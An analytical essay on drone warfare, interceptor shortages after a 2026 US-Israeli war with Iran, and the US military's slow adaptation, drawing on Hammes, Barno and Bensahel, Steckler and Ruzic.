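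A refinery can't hide or disperse any more than an air base can, so Hammes's exception covers ports, power stations and much of what a modern country depends on. The column repeats his claim about defence but doesn't mention the exception. It may be more useful to ask which side has more large, fixed things to protect than which side is attacking. Hammes comes close to this when he says that the new weapons favour insurgents, who have little infrastructure to lose.

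Hammes hopes that a dominant defence will deter war. He relies on the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who argued that leaders are more likely to start wars when conquest looks easy. Cheap drones make conquest harder, but they also let a government bombard a neighbour for years without conquering anything. Hammes himself expected great-power wars to be "bloodier, longer, and more financially ruinous".

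### Iran and the price of an interceptor

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran used drones to keep pressure on several Gulf states at once. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, which covers the first week, found that Iran used them mainly to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up expensive interceptors, and less to cause direct military damage. Iran saved its better missiles for selected targets.

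In the first 16 days of the war, American and allied crews fired over 1,700 Patriot interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*. A Patriot costs $3.4 million and an Iranian drone about $35,000, so a defender who fires one Patriot at a drone spends nearly a hundred times as much as the attacker. That shot can still be worthwhile if it saves a radar worth hundreds of millions. The ratio also doesn't apply to every Patriot fired, because crews needed some of them against ballistic missiles.

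Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem than their cost. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, says there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range system, for stopping ballistic missiles. Each Patriot that a crew fires at a drone leaves one fewer to use against ballistic missiles.

In October, *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London had cited an estimate that US forces used 1,060 to 1,430 of about 2,330 Patriots in the 39-day campaign. Park put the remaining stock at under 1,000 in late July. The sources are harder to reconcile on THAAD, since the institute's figures of 190 to 290 used out of about 360 would leave between 70 and 170, but Park estimated about 250. The institute expected the most depleted stocks to take at least three years to refill. In November,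 Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) still described a few stocks as "critically short". NEWSru.co.il's *CSIS* (2026) reported that the United States had enough munitions for another war with Iran, but Fletcher's *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (2026) described concern about a war with China. The Pentagon has asked for far more munitions in its 2027 budget, and CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* judged the increase necessary but insufficient.

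The shortage reportedly persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). If so, Iran's drones and missiles did help the defender, though not in the way Hammes describes. They hadn't stopped American and Israeli aircraft from bombing Iran for weeks, but they had made a second round of Iranian retaliation hard to absorb.

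Defenders can also use cheap weapons. Ukraine shoots down more than 90 percent of Russia's Shaheds with the help of interceptor drones that cost as little as $1,000, and the Gulf states signed agreements to get Ukraine's expertise after the war began. According to The Cipher Brief, the United States had earlier turned down an offer of help and changed its mind after Iranian drones began killing Americans. A Shahed costs up to 35 times as much as one of these interceptors, not counting the defender's misses, radars and crews. But if Ukraine stopped 90 percent of the 5,500 drones Russia sent in October 2025, about 550 still got through, or 18 a day.

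### Is this a revolution?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and two colleagues studied the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over. They rejected the common claims that drones favour the attacker, narrow the gap between strong and weak states, and do away with close combat. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Drones, they argue, are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and work well only with support from the rest of a capable military.

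Their first conclusion is consistent with Hammes's view that drones favour the defender, but the second conflicts with his argument in *Defence Dominance* (2021) that cheap weapons let small states deter larger ones. Ukraine's experience gives some support to both sides. It has held off a much larger army, but its drones work alongside Delta, a system that combines reports from satellites, radars, sensors and phones, and reaches units through the Starlink satellite network. A country that bought only the drones would get much less from them.

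Calcara and colleagues wrote before either side in Ukraine was using small drones on today's scale. In the cases they studied, losing a drone could be a serious setback. Ukraine was reportedly losing thousands a month by early 2024 and planned to build a million that year. Air defences and jamming still matter when drones are this cheap, but a commander can plan to lose most of the drones and still hit the target. I think this is the strongest reason to believe that large numbers of drones have changed something.

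Very little of this evidence concerns swarms, although Hammes and the column both base their forecasts on them. Russia and Iran send Shaheds in large waves, which can exhaust the defences even if the drones don't coordinate. Coordinated drones could also replace those shot down on the way to a radar, and avoid attacking targets that others had already destroyed. Hammes saw only "early forms" of swarm use in Ukraine in 2024. The United States first used LUCAS, its own copy of the Shahed, in the opening attacks on Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. Hammes describes LUCAS in his slides as capable of swarming, but its use in combat doesn't show that it swarmed.

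## Whether the US military can adapt

Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that LUCAS flew in combat less than a year after SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won the contract to build it. Few American weapons arrive so quickly. In their June 2018 column, Barno and Bensahel criticized a "broken" acquisition system that takes decades to develop a new weapon, and a military "heavily over-invested" in legacy systems. They thought China's "new mover advantage" came partly from having fewer companies and officials with an interest in preserving old weapons.

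Slow development and legacy systems are related problems. The F-35 took roughly 20 years to develop, according to *The Illusion of Readiness* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs. When a weapon takes that long, many of the decisions behind it are already old when it enters service.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives examples of the interests that keep old weapons in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better suited to heavy jamming. Congressional committees have repeatedly refused because they dislike the Air Force's plans for a replacement. Politicians of both parties have also defended the Littoral Combat Ship, despite its long record of faults and cost overruns, to protect thousands of manufacturing jobs. Barno and Bensahel mostly wanted officers to think differently about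 future war, but in the Global Hawk's case the officers already wanted to change.

### Ten beliefs that could fail

In April 2018 Barno and Bensahel listed ten assumptions that could lead to disaster if they proved wrong, including the one about air attack. They were thinking of the pre-war certainty that "the bomber will always get through". By the end of 1943, American bombers had suffered such heavy losses in daylight raids on Germany that commanders suspended the offensive until long-range fighters could protect them.

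One of the ten assumptions was that the US military still knew how to fight a major war. During the Cold War, the REFORGER exercises in Germany involved as many as 125,000 troops. Nothing on that scale had replaced them. Computer simulations can train a headquarters, but they can't show whether tens of thousands of soldiers will cross an ocean with their supplies. Another assumption was that advanced weapons would work in wartime, but Navy crews often knew when a practice missile would come and from where, so they could tune their systems for it. Barno and Bensahel also doubted that the military could keep its plans secret on classified networks, since the Allies had read German and Japanese messages throughout the Second World War.

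Barno and Bensahel's point about aircraft carriers is that Chinese missiles outrange the carriers' jets. China's DF-21 missile could hit a ship more than 1,300 miles away. The Navy's new F-35C could fly about 1,200 nautical miles there and back, so it could reach a target about 600 nautical miles (690 ordinary miles) away. A carrier that stayed out of the missile's range would be nearly twice as far from the Chinese coast as its jets could reach without refuelling in the air.

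Major James King, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, agreed about major war and explained why the problem would be hard to fix. After Vietnam, the Army rebuilt itself with new equipment, a new doctrine and large exercises, all directed at one obvious enemy. This time, King saw only a new doctrine taking shape. Live-fire exercises at home bases had rarely involved more than a company, and the main training centres had only recently begun running them for brigades. The Army also had no single enemy to prepare for. King thought war with North Korea was much more likely than war with Russia, yet most training scenarios didn't use North Korean tactics.

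### Why officers should read novels

Barno and Bensahel advised officers to read fiction about future war, such as *Ghost Fleet*, *Automated Valor* and *Kill Decision*, alongside military history. They wanted to counter the pull of past experience, which they call linear thinking. A novelist can imagine a battle in space, which has no historical precedent, and work out who would lose contact with whom. They hoped such reading would prevent another "failure of imagination" like the one before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

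This advice is easy to follow and probably good, but readers can't learn from a novel how likely its war is. A vivid story might also become a new "subconscious compass" and leave an officer prepared only for a war like the one in *Ghost Fleet*. War games have an advantage here because a live opponent can disrupt a player's plan. *The Illusion of Readiness* recommends games in which players have incomplete information and failing communications. It cites Admiral Chester Nimitz's remark that, after the pre-war gaming, only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise, but adds that Washington had failed to anticipate Pearl Harbor.

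### The adaptation gap

By 2020 Barno and Bensahel had turned from imagining the next war to considering how a military copes when it predicts the wrong one. *Falling into the Adaptation Gap* (Barno and Bensahel, 2020) defined the gap as the difference between the war a military predicts and the war it gets. It quoted former defence secretary Robert Gates, who said of American predictions since Vietnam, "We have never once gotten it right."

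Barno and Bensahel gave three reasons why the gap was growing. The United States faced more kinds of threats, from China and Russia to regional powers and armed groups. Future wars would extend into space and cyberspace. Technology was also changing exponentially, and they noted that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users while Pokémon Go took 19 days.

The comparison with Pokémon Go is weak because a free game for phones people already own can spread much faster than anything that has to be manufactured. The war in Ukraine has since provided better evidence. According to *The Illusion of Readiness*, each side now responds to the other's improvements in drones and jamming so fast that an innovation can be obsolete within three weeks.

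Barno and Bensahel thought the gap was wider for the United States than for its likely enemies. An enemy can prepare mainly for a war with America in its own region, while America has to prepare for war in all of those regions. The United States also tends to defend the existing order, so an enemy usually chooses when and how to attack.

### Fast soldiers, slow headquarters

In the 2020 column, Barno and Bensahel introduced their book, *Adaptation Under Fire*, in which they ask whether the US military can adapt quickly enough and conclude that it probably can't. They examine doctrine (how a force intends to fight), technology and leadership, first in 20th-century wars and then at length in Iraq and Afghanistan.

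Barno and Bensahel found that front-line units often adapted very well. When roadside bombs began to destroy vehicles in Iraq, soldiers and marines used their maintenance shops to make improvised armour, and the designs spread through the force. In Afghanistan in early 2002, Apache pilots had to fight in mountains with a helicopter designed for attacks deep behind enemy lines. They quickly worked out new tactics for supporting soldiers on the ground.

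Barno and Bensahel found "abysmal failures" at higher levels. Improvised armour gave limited protection against larger bombs, and troops needed MRAPs, vehicles built to withstand mines and ambushes. The Army and Marine Corps resisted buying them for several years, until Gates intervened. The Army also repeatedly refused to buy Palantir's intelligence software for its troops in Afghanistan, although Marines and special forces had used it to avoid deadly attacks. The software threatened the Army's own, less effective system.

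*The Illusion of Readiness* says the Pentagon celebrates how quickly the MRAP was produced, which took 20 months. Steckler says hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays. Both accounts can be true if the 20 months leave out the years when the services didn't want the vehicle.

The contrast reflects people's circumstances as well as their character. A sergeant who welds a steel plate to a truck will be riding in it the next day and doesn't have to cancel anyone's programme, whereas an official who buys Palantir's software has to admit that the Army's own system was a mistake. The book includes a success at the top, the 2006 counterinsurgency manual, but General David Petraeus produced it by going around the Army bureaucracy, according to Greenwald's (2021) review, *Adaptation Under Fire*.

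An institution can be as slow to drop a bad idea as to accept a good one, and the Army's pairing of the Apache with the Shadow drone is an example. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force teamed Apaches with drones, and its commander told Steckler that mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some of the weather an Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

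### Recommendations and reviews

The book makes 20 recommendations. Barno and Bensahel want exercises in which the opposing side can act freely, and they want units to practise with damaged communications. They say all military equipment should be able to work without networks or satellites. They also want the services to grade officers on adaptability, hold a yearly competition in rapid adaptation, and send more officers to civilian graduate schools.

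Greenwald, a retired officer who taught at the Joint Advanced Warfighting School, liked the book but thought it unfair to military education. His school assessed students more than 40 times and routinely failed colonels on academic grounds. He also thought it illogical to compare war colleges with Johns Hopkins, where Barno and Bensahel teach, because its master's students are 26 on average and chosen very selectively. Greenwald was defending his own profession, but he had a point that the students differ. He addressed the worry that officers who study mainly with other officers will come to think alike only by noting that the colleges have hired more civilian teachers.

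Captain James Kennedy of the US Air Force, in his review of *Adaptation under Fire*, said the book's biggest flaw was its focus on the Army and land wars. This matters for the 2018 forecast, which relied heavily on missiles, satellites and ships, because a crew can't weld together a better satellite. Kennedy also found the criticism of senior commanders especially convincing because Barno had held the top American command in Afghanistan. David McKiernan, one of the generals the book criticises, commanded there a few years later, so Barno knew the job well but was also judging a successor.

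*#WavellReviews ‘Adaptation under Fire’*, published on the British site Wavell Room, valued the book as a way to think about adaptation as routine, though many countries had treated it as exceptional.

### What to buy for a war nobody can predict

The book is hard to reconcile with the June 2018 column. If nobody can predict the next war, it is unclear why the US military "must" buy masses of autonomous drones for it.

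Part of the answer is that some predictions are easier than others. Diplomatic Courier's *Adaptation Under Fire* quotes a longer version of Gates's remark, in which he refers to "the nature and location" of the next conflict. A planner can be wrong about the location and still be right that cheap drones will matter, because they would be useful in many places. They have mattered in both Ukraine and the Gulf.

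The details are much harder to get right. If a drone's guidance or radio may be obsolete in three weeks, stockpiling a million identical drones is a large bet that their design will still work when they are needed. It would be safer to pay for factories that can change their designs, and for drones that can take a new radio. The rule that equipment should work without satellites is similarly useful because it makes sense in almost any war against a capable enemy.

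The book's examples also complicate the argument against legacy systems. The Apache, which pilots adapted so well in 2002, dates from the rebuilding after Vietnam. The MRAP was the new vehicle needed for the war, but King noted that it had a much shorter useful life than the Army's older tanks and helicopters. A weapon's age is therefore a poor guide to whether the military should keep it. The military would do better to ask what else the weapon can do and what the money could buy instead.

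In 2020 Barno and Bensahel warned that the next enemy might be neither Russia nor China, and might fight "in an entirely unexpected way". The enemy in 2026 was Iran, but its drones were no surprise. Russia had been firing the same type at Ukraine for years, and the US government had turned down Ukrainian help against them, so better prediction would not have made the US military better prepared.

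Barno and Bensahel (2022) also warned in *The Other Big Lessons That the U.S. Army Should Learn from Ukraine* that the Army could too easily ignore lessons that threatened its new doctrine and expensive investments. Foreign Affairs quoted the warning in February 2026, nearly four years later.

### Hundreds of drones instead of thousands

The Pentagon tried to buy cheap autonomous weapons quickly. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, promising "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 the program had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, drones that attack by crashing into the target. Switchblades had performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine. They cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones used there cost less than $1,000.

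Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler how bureaucracy had held it back. It didn't have its own budget line, because its leaders wanted to avoid creating "new bureaucracy". The money came through the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. American industry also lacked the capacity to build drones in large numbers.

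The Trump administration has since set larger aims. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force and says this will take more than adding AI to existing ways of working. The Pentagon has merged many of its buying offices and abolished its slow process for approving requirements. The Drone Dominance programme offers more than $1 billion in contracts. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first phase by more than ten points out of 100.

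Defense One has reported a Pentagon plan to spend $50 billion on drone warfare. That would be about 3 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget requested for 2027, even if all of it fell in that year. Its effect depends heavily on the price of each drone. At the Switchblade's price, $50 billion would buy 500,000 drones, with nothing left for crews or storage. Ukraine, which uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, would go through that many in less than two months. At $1,000 each, the same money would buy 50 million.

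### Eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example, and asks which of them would give way in a total war with an equally powerful enemy.

| Barrier | An example from Steckler | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
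| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Slow to change at first, then likely to give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Switchblade purchase | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress kept the Global Hawk | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | US factory workers earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones | Output would rise, but batteries, rare earths and basic chips would stay scarce |
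| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter flew a year after its contract but needed six more years of development and testing | Faster, with some minimum of safety |
| Integration into units | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Could still take months or years |
| Human oversight | In Afghanistan in the late 2010s, pilots could wait up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps would speed up, but people would still approve the use of force |

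Steckler would keep some of these barriers. The Army issued untested body armour in the early 2000s, and in the Second World War more B-29 bombers were lost to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent. The cuts go against what Barno and Bensahel asked for in April 2018, when they worried that weapons looked good only because the tests were too easy. Soldiers can test a cheap drone at the front. If one fails, a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it," but a warship's crew can't do that when its missile defence fails.

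### Is the gap institutional?

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that America's problem is institutional, not technological. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while adversaries adapt in six to 18 months. His main example is Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Sanctions left its makers short of parts, so they accepted rough solutions and improved them with each production run.

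Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. If a $30 million Reaper drone destroys 100 targets, it costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs a tenth as much. The measure is useful but easy to skew. At the 77.7 percent hit rate Russia claimed for its Lancets, a $30,000 munition would cost at least $38,600 per hit, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target. Even if every munition destroyed its target, a Reaper that survived to destroy 1,000 targets would match its cost of $30,000 per target, before counting the Reaper's missiles and crew or the value of its surveillance.

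Ruzic has less evidence for his case about China. He argues that China combines Western technology with Russian speed, but he infers this from exercises, official writings and industrial policy. China has no recent battles to learn from, which was General He's complaint in 2018. It may be good at adapting, but exercises can't show how it would adapt to an enemy that was trying to win.

Ruzic proposes testing weapons with allies at war, paying contractors for results in combat, and making fast programmes such as Replicator permanent. He says the Pentagon could do all this under existing authorities, without a larger budget. Replicator's record casts doubt on that claim, because it relied on existing money and contracts, which the officials who spoke to Steckler blamed for much of its failure. Ruzic does ask for dedicated funding for the fast programmes, which would remove one cause of that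 failure, but without a larger budget the money would have to come from programmes with defenders in Congress.

The institutional explanation also leaves out factories. One manufacturer told Steckler that drone components cost "literally 100 times more" in the United States because American weapons can't use Chinese parts. Better procurement rules could encourage companies to make those parts domestically, but the factories would still take years to build. Ruzic also assumes that the West will keep its lead in AI, while Scharre (2026) expects the United States to have no lead in AI or drones.

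### How long the war lasts

Clark, Crone and Patt argue in *The Quick and the Dead*, a March 2026 Hudson Institute report, that a force that adapts faster "over repeated engagements" can decisively defeat one with superior firepower. Steckler thinks that what the United States improvises in combat will matter far less than what it built and practised with beforehand. Much of this disagreement is about how long a war lasts, because a force can recover from a bad start over several years but has to fight with what it already owns if the first few weeks decide the war.

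Barno and Bensahel doubted in April 2018 that the US military could adjust in time to avoid defeat. In December 2024 they published a column called "America is Not Prepared for a Protracted War".

Ukraine's commanders at first resisted the small drones that their army now depends on, but changed their minds under pressure from the front. They would not have had the chance to do so if Russia had won in three days, as it had planned.
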